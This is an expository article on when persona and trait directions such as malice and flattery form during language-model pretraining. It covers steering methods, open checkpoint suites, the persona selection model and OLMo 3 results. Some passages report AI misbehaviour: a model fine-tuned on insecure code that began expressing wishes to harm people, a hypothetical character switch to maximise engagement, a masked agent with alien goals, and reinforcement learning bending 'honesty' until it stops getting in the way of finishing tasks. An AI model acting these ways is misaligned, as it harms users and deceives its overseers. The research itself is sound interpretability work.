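# When persona and trait directions form during language-model pretraining

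## Trait directions, persona vectors and training checkpoints

A trait direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait in the text the model writes, such as malice, flattery or humour. The activations lie further along the direction when the text shows more of the trait, and adding the direction to the activations while the model writes tends to strengthen the trait in the output. Researchers have used these directions mostly on finished chat assistants, to monitor and change their behaviour. More recently, they have begun to ask where the directions come from. An assistant starts as a network of random numbers, spends weeks or months learning to predict ordinary text, and only then is trained as an assistant. A direction for malice in the finished assistant could in principle have formed at any point in this process.

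Researchers can study this question experimentally because several developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at many points in training. A researcher can look for the direction in an early checkpoint and test it. The onset of a direction is the earliest checkpoint at which a stated test succeeds. It depends a good deal on the test, and also on how often the developer saved checkpoints.

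### The residual stream and linear directions

The models discussed here are all transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. If the vector had only three numbers, a layer might receive (1, 0, 2), compute the update (0.5, 1, −1), and pass (1.5, 1, 1) to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

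Real vectors are much longer. The smallest model in the Pythia suite has 512 numbers per token and 6 layers, and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. For the same reason, a researcher can add a vector at some layer, and the remaining layers will process it like any other contribution.

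The idea behind trait directions is that many concepts correspond to straight lines in activation space. Under this idea, a given trait and layer have a vector u of length one whose dot product with the activation (the sum of the products of their matching entries) rises with the strength of the trait. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. A trait could involve several directions, or a curved region that no single line fits well, so a direction that works is best treated as a useful summary of what the network computes.

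### Extracting a persona vector

Much of the recent work builds on a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Persona Vectors* and designed for chat models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and adapt it to models that have had no training as assistants.

1. Write pairs of contrasting instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. Combine them with a set of questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow the original protocol in using 5 phrasings and 20 questions, hence 100 prompts per trait.
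2. Let the model answer under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a second language model, the judge, score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and from 0 to 100 for coherence. Discard answers that fail on either score.
4. For each remaining answer, average the residual-stream activations at one chosen layer over the tokens the model generated.
5. Average these over all trait-expressing answers, do the same for the trait-opposing answers, and subtract. The difference is the persona vector.

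Chen and colleagues put the instruction in a system prompt, the block of text that tells a chat assistant how to behave. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned to obey system prompts and continues whatever text it receives. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore describe a character called Alex in the third person, as someone bent on causing harm or as someone guided by a strong conscience. They follow the description with the opening of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and use the model's continuation in place of an answer. Their judge is GPT-4.1-mini, with a cut-off of 50 on both scores. Two people who compared pairs of continuations agreed with the judge about 91% of the time, but each pair contained one continuation the judge had scored below 20 and one it had scored above 70, so the check provides little evidence about borderline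 cases.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the model has produced five continuations.

| Continuation | Description of Alex | Malice score | Coherence score | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | 85 | 80 | (6, 3, 1) |
| B | malicious | 70 | 65 | (4, 5, 3) |
| C | malicious | 60 | 20 | (−4, 1, 11) |
| D | kind | 3 | 75 | (2, 0, 3) |
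| E | kind | 5 | 85 | (0, 2, 1) |

The filter removes C, which is malicious but barely intelligible. The mean of A and B is (5, 4, 2), the mean of D and E is (1, 1, 2), and the persona vector is the difference, (4, 3, 0). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is u = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The third number is 0 because it averages 2 in both sets. Anything else the two sets of text have in common, such as being in English or being about Alex, cancels in the same way, which is why the method uses contrasting prompts.

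We can now score a text by taking the dot product of its mean activation with u. The malicious mean scores 6.4 and the kind mean scores 1.4. A new text with mean activation (6, 1, 5) scores 5.4, which is closer to the malicious mean.

Other recipes differ mainly in the last step. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) feed the model pairs of ready-made prompts, take the difference in activation at the last token of each pair, and compute the first principal component of those differences, the direction along which they vary most. Unlike the persona-vector recipe, this method does not require the model to write anything before a direction can be extracted, which matters for dating when the direction forms.

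### Steering and cosine similarity

Steering means adding a scaled direction to the activations while the model generates text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

h ← h + c · μ · u

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, u is the persona vector scaled to length one, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer in the model under test, and c is a number the researcher picks. In the toy model, let μ be 4 and c be 0.5, so that the push has length 2, and let the model be in the middle of a harmless text with h = (1, 2, 2). Steering adds (1.6, 1.2, 0) and gives (2.6, 3.2, 2). The reading along u goes from 2.0 to 4.0, just past the midpoint between the kind and malicious means, and the third number stays as it was.

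The study adds the factor μ to Chen and colleagues' formula. Comparing checkpoints requires something like it because the typical length of activations varies a lot over pretraining, especially early on, so a push of fixed length could overwhelm one checkpoint and barely affect another. With the rescaling, c = 0.5 always means a push half as long as a typical activation. The study uses this value for malice, flattery and rudeness in the OLMo 3 base checkpoints. Larger values of c do not always give better results, because a hard enough push makes the text incoherent.

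To measure the steering effect, the researchers give the model neutral prompts that don't describe Alex's character and have the judge score the continuations with and without steering. If the average malice score is 4 without steering and 40 with it, the steering effect is 36. Because the prompts are neutral, the increase has to come from the added vector and not from an instruction in the text.

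Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions from two checkpoints align. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and the vectors' lengths do not affect it. Suppose an early checkpoint yields (4, 3, 0) and a late one yields (0, 3, 4). The dot product is 9, both lengths are 5, and the cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees.

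That looks like poor agreement, but a push of length 2 along the early direction still moves the activation 0.72 units along the late one. The early vector can therefore steer the late model, only less efficiently, with most of the push going off sideways. High dimensions also change what counts as a low number. Two directions drawn at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.36 would be far outside the range of accident. (It would not follow that the overlap concerns the trait. Two persona vectors from the same model are not random draws, and they can share a component that reflects, say, a dramatic style of writing.)

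Cosine similarity is meaningful for comparing trait directions between checkpoints of one training run, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. It means little between runs, because a model trained from a different random initialization may represent the same trait along entirely different coordinates. If the models differ in width, their vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity can't be computed directly.

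### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained in the usual sequence of stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them. Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. The model is given a batch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. At this stage, nobody tells the model to be an assistant or anything else.

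Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage of training on longer documents then produces the base model, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out chains of reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later training. The base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-like text, so a checkpoint from before midtraining is cleaner evidence of what ordinary pretraining produces by itself.

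Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. Much of the reward in OLMo 3 comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The developers published a checkpoint from the end of each stage, so researchers can see which stage changes a trait.

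Other developers use different post-training methods, so "the post-trained model" means something different from one model family to the next. Apertus-Instruct went through SFT and preference training. AmberChat was only fine-tuned on example conversations, while AmberSafe was fine-tuned and then trained with DPO.

### The open checkpoint suites

Most published models include only the final weights. Research on trait directions uses or could use six sets of models whose checkpoints and training data are public.

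*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) was the first suite built for this kind of work. All its models saw the same data in the same order, so differences between the sizes do not come from the data, and the suite includes a second copy of each model trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the five smallest sizes, two of them smaller than any in the original paper, with nine new random seeds each, changing the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Amber and Crystal come from LLM360, a project that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (*LLM360*, 2023) started because model developers were growing more secretive. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the Crystal model, which the earlier paper calls CrystalCoder. Apertus, a Swiss project, was trained on text in more than 1,800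 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Public checkpoints | Training data | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model: every 2.1 billion tokens, plus extra ones in the first 1,000 steps | public, exact order reproducible | none in the suite |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten seeds per size | 300 billion | 154 per run, same spacing | public, with the order for each seed | none in the suite |
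| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360, about every 3.5 billion tokens | public, in 360 chunks | AmberChat, AmberSafe |
| Crystal | 6.7 billion | about 1.4 trillion | 136 to 152, depending on the account | public | CrystalChat |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion, then midtraining | about every 4 billion tokens for the 7-billion model | public | after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
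| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | about every 210 billion tokens for the 8-billion model | public sources, with scripts to rebuild the corpus | Apertus-Instruct |

Among the checkpoint suites, Pythia has the finest coverage of the first few billion tokens, with checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. However, its largest model is weak by current standards, and the suite includes no assistant trained from it. OLMo 3 has both early checkpoints and a full set of post-trained models. Apertus also has a post-trained model, but its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, so researchers can't observe anything forming before then. Its developers also filtered toxic text out of the corpus, which could affect results about malice.

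Amber has technical problems, especially in its early checkpoints. The team at first saved checkpoints at reduced numerical precision. It also never saved the state of the optimizer, the training algorithm's running record of past adjustments, so this record was reset whenever training resumed. Crystal's data mix changed during training. The first 345 billion tokens were about 95% natural language, the next 927 billion were 63% code, and the final phase was mostly Python and web code. If a direction starts to work late in Crystal, the reason may be the change in data as well as the amount of training.

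Apart from PolyPythias, these suites have only one run for each size and data set, so it is unclear how much the date when a direction forms would shift if the developers trained the model again. The PolyPythias results are fairly reassuring, because van der Wal and colleagues found similar learning trajectories across seeds, except in two runs at 410 million parameters that had sudden spikes in training loss. But they measured benchmark scores and linguistic features, not persona vectors, and their largest model is less than a tenth the size of the models in which researchers have looked for persona vectors.

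### Tokens, steps and percentages

Papers often state when something forms as a percentage of training, but these percentages are almost meaningless when compared across suites, because the runs differ in length. OLMo 3 had trained on 21 billion tokens by step 5,000, or 4.2 million tokens per step, so it had trained on about 12.6 billion by step 3,000. That is 0.21% of its 5.9 trillion tokens. (Moskvoretskii and colleagues write 0.22% because they round 12.6 up to 13 before dividing.) The same 12.6 billion tokens would be 4.2% of a Pythia run. The table repeats this calculation for all the runs, and for the 210 billion tokens at which the Apertus checkpoints begin.

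| Run | Total tokens | 12.6 billion tokens as a share | 210 billion tokens as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.30 trillion | 4.2% | 70% |
| Amber | 1.26 trillion | 1.0% | 17% |
| Crystal | 1.37 trillion | 0.9% | 15% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 0.21% | 3.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 0.08% | 1.4% |

At 1.4% of training, Apertus has already trained on more than two thirds as many tokens as a Pythia model does in its full run, so a direction reported at that checkpoint is not as early as the percentage suggests. The percentage also depends on the length of the run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues first planned to train Apertus on 9 trillion tokens and later extended the run; under the original plan, the same checkpoint would have been at 2.3%. In October 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) described a continuation of the 8-billion-parameter model by roughly 4 trillion further tokens of text,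 images and audio. Counted over that longer run, the same checkpoint is at 1.1%.

Step numbers have a similar defect, because the amount of text per step varies. Three thousand steps cover 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia and twice that in OLMo 3. In Apertus, the batch size doubled partway through training, so a late step covers twice as much text as an early one.

Token count is the best of the three measures of training progress, and some evidence suggests that it tracks what a model has learned. Van der Wal and colleagues note that their models begin giving non-random answers around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. This is close to the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues had seen a basic copying mechanism appear in other models. Token count is still imperfect, because a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of code teach a model different things. How fast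 a model's weights change also depends on its position in the learning-rate schedule, which in turn depends on the planned length of the run.

### Four meanings of "the direction has formed"

Even when studies measure training progress the same way, they can reach different conclusions about when a direction forms because they use different tests. "The direction for malice has formed" can mean at least four things.

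It can mean that the model expresses the trait when prompted. Moskvoretskii and colleagues track this with a pass rate, the share of continuations that score at least 50 for the trait after a description calling for it. This tests behaviour and doesn't involve a direction. A checkpoint can fail because it cannot yet write connected sentences or because it does not pick up on the description, and neither failure is much evidence of how the model represents malice.

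It can mean that a simple linear classifier, or probe, can tell from the activations whether a text shows the trait. The model doesn't have to write the text itself, so a probe can succeed at checkpoints too early for the persona-vector recipe. The PolyPythias study trained probes for seven properties across the whole run, of which sentiment is the closest to a trait. Scores for most of the properties began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000, or between 2 and 21 billion tokens. Because a classifier can learn to extract labels even from random activations, van der Wal and colleagues penalize complicated probes and compare each result with the untrained model at step 0. A successful probe still shows only that the information is in the activations, and later layers may not use it.

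Steering can test whether a direction affects a checkpoint's output. The researcher extracts the direction from a checkpoint, adds it back to that checkpoint's activations, and sees whether the text changes. If it does, that is causal evidence, which is stronger than a correlation. A negative result is harder to interpret. The direction may be missing or noisy, the later layers may not yet be able to turn it into text, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. With the persona-vector recipe, the test also cannot succeed until at least some prompted continuations pass the filter, because the recipe computes the vector from those continuations. The first checkpoint where steering works is therefore the latest point at which the representation could have formed, and it may have formed earlier.

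Finally, it can mean that the direction steers later models. In a transfer test, researchers extract the direction from one checkpoint and add it to a later one, such as the finished assistant. Because the later model writes fluently, the test can reveal a usable direction in a checkpoint that writes too poorly to show a clear effect. Success shows that the old direction overlaps with something the later model responds to, but the overlap can be far from complete, as the vectors with a cosine of 0.36 showed. Transfer tests bear most directly on the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them.

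She and colleagues found that Crystal checkpoints could express anger on request well before adding an anger direction had any effect on them, whereas in OLMo 3, vectors from checkpoints with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as later ones. The spacing between checkpoints also makes it harder to tell when a direction forms. She and colleagues tested a Crystal checkpoint every 15,000 steps, or every 65 billion tokens, so if there had been an onset at 12.6 billion tokens, it would have come before their first comparable checkpoint.

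## Why next-word prediction might produce representations of character

Learning to predict the next token can leave a base model with a direction for malice, even though nobody labels pretraining text as malicious or kind. The usual explanation is that a model predicts text better if it infers what kind of person is writing.

### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022) observes in *Language Models as Agent Models* that people write with particular beliefs and goals. Documents in a large corpus often contradict each other, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so the most common opinions about rutabagas are little help in predicting the rest of a sentence that sets out to give the best evidence for this belief. The model has to predict what else a person who holds it would think.

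Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then affect what the models write. A probe can test whether the representations exist, but testing whether they affect the output requires an intervention such as steering.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict the text of a toy encyclopedia. It had 10,000 articles of ten statements each, and each article had a single author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. The articles did not label the author's type, but a linear classifier could identify it from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas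 set the network's initial state to the average state from type A articles, it produced text like a type A author's 89% of the time, compared with 31% without the intervention.

These articles contain little besides the author's beliefs, so the network had little else to learn. Andreas also describes a more natural case, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. But sentiment is also one of the main ways product reviews differ, whereas a model trained on general web text has many other things to learn besides a trait like malice.

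### What the author's type is worth in bits

An example illustrates how large the incentive might be. Suppose 10% of the authors in a corpus are hostile and 3% of their words are insults, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Insults then make up 0.39% of all words. A model that ignores authorship gives every word a 0.39% chance of being an insult, while one that distinguishes the two groups uses 3% for hostile authors and 0.1% for the rest.

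A model that gives probability p to what actually comes next has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, and pretraining lowers the average loss. The table includes only the loss from predicting whether each word is an insult.

| Author | Share of authors | Bits per word, type ignored | Bits per word, type known | Saving over 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10% | 0.2455 | 0.1944 | 51 bits |
| Other | 90% | 0.0136 | 0.0114 | 2.2 bits |
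| Average | | 0.0368 | 0.0297 | 7.1 bits |

Knowing the type saves an average of about 0.007 bits per word. A model that has to infer the type from the text, and updates its estimate correctly after every word, loses at most 0.47 bits on average compared with a model given the type at the start, however long the text is. This limit is the uncertainty about the type before the first word, the entropy of a 10/90 split. Over 1,000 words, inferring the type therefore still saves more than 6.6 bits.

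Each insult multiplies the odds that the author is hostile by 30, and each word that isn't an insult multiplies them by about 0.97. If the first word is an insult, the probability of a hostile author rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance that the next word is also an insult becomes 2.3%, six times the average. If the first 100 words contain no insult, the probability of a hostile author falls to 0.6%.

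Next-word prediction therefore favors representing something about the author, but not necessarily a trait. In this example, a model could get the full improvement in prediction by counting insults, without representing hostility more broadly. The case for a trait is stronger if hostile authors also threaten people, mock them and assume bad faith, because a single estimate of hostility then improves many predictions.

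Even if predicting the next word leads a model to estimate a character trait, it doesn't follow that the estimate lies along a straight line in the residual stream. Whether it does may depend on how often the trait appears in the data. Nor does the argument establish when the estimate forms. Learning common words and basic grammar reduces prediction error much more per word, so one might expect a model to learn character late. But it could learn a crude version of hostility from little more than the vocabulary of insults.

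### Why shared traits matter

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors have other things in common, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent this group of authors, which they call a persona. On their account, the model can then carry truthfulness over from one topic to another, rather than learning only a list of habits, but it could not do this if the data contained no such group.

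The researchers tested this with artificial arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. Four simulated authors wrote the equations. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two used it at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so none was truthful in general.

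The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each corpus. They then trained a linear probe on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the corpus contained a truthful group. Models trained on that corpus also extended an author's truthfulness to operators they had never seen that author use. The weaker result without the group follows partly from the design, because that corpus has no general truthfulness for a probe to detect. The more informative finding is that next-token prediction was enough for the models to learn the group when the corpus contained one.

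The evidence from Alpaca, a full-sized chat model, is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues found that a probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, but only moderately well, with an F1 score of about 65%. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise the share, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

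However, on a second set of questions, about common misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain on the first set could come from the shortcut of answering "no", which is often correct there. Because Alpaca had already been through instruction training, the experiment can't show whether the truthful persona came from pretraining.

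### Simulated characters

Since 2022, some writers on AI alignment have described base models as simulators. In this view, the network is like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text are like things that happen under those laws. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply this idea to chat assistants in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. In their account, the model maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing to one, and the distribution narrows as the text continues. After one insult in the example above, the distribution would put 77% of its weight on a hostile author.

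"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a game of 20 questions in which a chat assistant claims to have thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names it. If the player regenerates the last reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no single object was fixed at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues state that they take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. Their account describes behaviour, so it would hold even if nobody had found a persona vector. They do claim that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters, which later writers have disputed.

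### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-training. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, and they say that the idea isn't original to them. A copy on a discussion forum, *the persona selection model*, gives the formal statement:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what an assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative.
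2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the assistant's answer and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further.
4. To predict what an AI assistant will do, one should mainly ask what this character would do.

Marks and colleagues use the same calculation as in the insult example, with the assistant in place of the author, to explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. In both cases, the training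 examples are evidence about what kind of character would write them.

The hypothesis allows that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a tool. It also allows that the assistant need not be a single consistent character, and that the model can fall out of character or play it badly. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute.

A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have fitted a model that stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training examples didn't look careless, since about a sixth of them added an unrequested command giving every user full access to a file. The reader conceded that the bird example was harder to explain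 away. I put more weight on the reader's suggestion that surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that strongly controls the kind of broad misbehaviour Betley and colleagues had seen. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues also found their Assistant Axis in base models. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited features even if post-training had created many others.

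### An agent behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. In one extreme view, the network is an agent with alien goals that wears the assistant as a mask, usually pictured as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster) with a smiling face attached. In the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program.

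They also describe positions in between. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that selects among characters. If a developer rewarded user engagement, for example, this mechanism could switch to whichever character kept the user talking, even if none of the characters had that aim. Or the model might simulate an actor who plays the assistant, or a story in which the assistant later turns bad.

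Some of their observations count against the extreme views. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model would. That fits poorly with the view that the model is an agent pursuing its own goals everywhere. In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the assistant's turns, which wouldn't obviously happen if the model were purely simulating the assistant. The authors suggest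 that the assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they don't think these observations settle the matter.

### The case that post-training builds something new

The main rival view is that post-training itself builds much of the assistant's character. A simple version is that assistants seem human because developers train them to, and Anthropic grants in its short summary, *The persona selection model*, that there is some truth in this. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without pretraining, since networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

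It is not clear whether post-training gives language models new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues, who found that small pretrained models seemed to gain new abilities when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles, but also Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. Some features also exist only after post-training. These often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, all of which matter to an assistant's character. Such features made up less than 1% of the total in a study by Minder and colleagues, though even a small share could have a large effect on behaviour.

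Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing characters instead. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a plausible human character could have given the desired answers, so an existing character already fits most of the data. They also think training tends to adapt existing machinery rather than build a second version, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. Far more post-training would give a model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character, but they are unsure whether it would weaken the tendency to reuse characters. They didn't notice the hypothesis becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

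A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* quoted an intermediate view from the forecasting scenario AI 2027. In that scenario, post-training gives the model the character of a helpful assistant, using concepts from pretraining. Long reinforcement learning then gradually distorts that character, for example by changing what "honest" means until honesty no longer gets in the way of finishing tasks. The same character persists, but it ends up unlike anyone in the pretraining data.

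### What the views predict about trait directions

Most of this literature doesn't discuss persona vectors at particular checkpoints, so the predictions in the table are inferences from each view.

| View | Onset | Stability | Steering an assistant with a base-model vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author inference alone | during pretraining, if the trait helps prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
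| Persona selection | before post-training, at no particular time | post-training mostly preserves the direction | should work |
| Persona selection plus an outer agent | the same | the same | should work, unless the agent interferes |
| Gradual distortion | before post-training | drifts as reinforcement learning continues | should work at first, then weaken |
| New structure | the assistant's traits form in post-training | changes sharply at post-training | should work poorly for those traits |

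None of the views predicts that these directions form early in pretraining. A malice direction that formed 1% of the way through would fit persona selection no better than one that formed at 90%. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derive only the weaker prediction that base models should already contain persona representations. Finding an early date would add to what is known about training, but it would be no stronger evidence against the new-structure view than a late date in pretraining.

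We also can't use trait directions to determine whether there is an agent behind the character. The mask view and the operating-system view both hold that the model uses characters learned in pretraining, so both predict that the directions exist in the base model and still work in the assistant.

Transfer tests are more informative, but a success is limited evidence for persona selection because a moderate version of the new-structure view would also predict it. In that version, post-training builds the assistant's character and leaves the other characters alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take successful transfer to support the view that post-training "elicits rather than installs" personas. But a finished assistant can still write a villain in a story, so it probably keeps some representation of malice from pretraining, whatever its own character is made of. Adding the malice vector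 from pretraining might make the model act like such a villain.

To separate these views, researchers would need to study how post-training changes the assistant's ordinary behaviour. If it makes the assistant kinder by moving its activations away from malice along the base model's malice direction, that favours persona selection. If the kindness depends on features that the base model lacks, that favours new structure. The GPT-4o result is closer to this kind of evidence than a transfer test is, but it doesn't show how post-training produced the assistant's ordinary behaviour, because it concerns later fine-tuning that made a finished assistant worse.

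The persona selection model is about whole characters with beliefs and goals, whereas a persona vector measures one trait. A base model could have directions for malice, flattery and humour and still lack anything that combines them into a particular character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also note that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

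## When persona vectors first work in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Persona vectors for malice, flattery and rudeness first work in OLMo 3 after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. A vector for humour appears later and never has much effect on the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found this in May 2026 by extracting vectors from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, adding each vector to the checkpoint it came from, and measuring how much the model's text changed. They repeated the experiment on 15 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model.

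The estimate for each trait at each checkpoint comes from a few hundred short continuations, and the early results are uneven.

### Design of the experiment

The study's four traits are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Evil means actively trying to harm or manipulate people. Sycophantic means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. Impolite covers dismissive and condescending behaviour, and humorous means preferring jokes and wordplay to plain statement.

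The researchers expected most of the change to come early, so they took 11 of the 17 OLMo 3 checkpoints from the first 210 billion tokens, or 3.5% of pretraining. The last two are from the end of midtraining and the end of the long-document stage, which both come after pretraining proper.

The extraction prompts for rudeness describe Alex either as having no patience for social niceties or as taking great care with other people's feelings. A situation follows, such as someone who has missed a basic point asking Alex to explain it again. The researchers sampled ten continuations per prompt, each at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

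To test a vector, they used 20 neutral prompts. With ten continuations each, this gives 200 continuations with steering and 200 without.

The steering rule, h ← h + c · μ · u, scales each steering addition in proportion to μ, the typical length of an activation at the checkpoint being tested. This makes checkpoints more comparable, but the same c can evidently disrupt earlier checkpoints more than later ones. In Apertus, steering towards malice with c = 0.5 made the text incoherent on the earliest checkpoints, so the researchers used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards.

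For OLMo 3, they kept the settings fixed for each trait, choosing values to keep the text coherent. Malice, flattery and rudeness used layer 16 of 32 with c = 0.5, and humour used layer 20 with c = 0.3. Relative to the activations, the push along the humour vector was therefore only 60% as long as the others, which matters when comparing the traits.

### Steering effects in OLMo 3

The table gives the steering effect at every base-model checkpoint, with an asterisk where the p-value is below 0.05. "Incoherent" means no vector could be computed because the continuations failed the coherence filter, and "no trait" means coherent continuations failed the trait filter.

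| Tokens | Malice | Flattery | Rudeness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent |
| 8.4 billion | no trait | incoherent | incoherent | no trait |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7* | +12.1* | +16.9* | no trait |
| 21.0 billion | +8.7 | +8.8 | +13.6* | +1.2 |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4* | +17.5* | +11.8* | +2.0* |
| 37.7 billion | +19.3* | +8.2 | +18.3* | no trait |
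| 41.9 billion | +11.5* | +20.9* | +22.5* | −1.0 |
| 62.9 billion | +20.0* | +6.6 | +24.5* | +1.7 |
| 83.9 billion | +18.6* | +7.6 | +25.6* | +5.3* |
| 126 billion | +10.0* | +12.9* | +25.0* | +2.4 |
| 210 billion | +17.8* | +7.2* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| 415 billion | +15.6* | +42.5* | +27.1* | +4.7* |
| 1.25 trillion | +16.6* | +22.1* | +31.5* | +2.1 |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6* | +13.6* | +25.4* | +8.2* |
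| 5.93 trillion (end of pretraining) | +19.0* | +30.4* | +32.0* | +8.9* |
| 6.03 trillion (after midtraining) | +10.7* | +36.2* | +42.2* | +5.7* |
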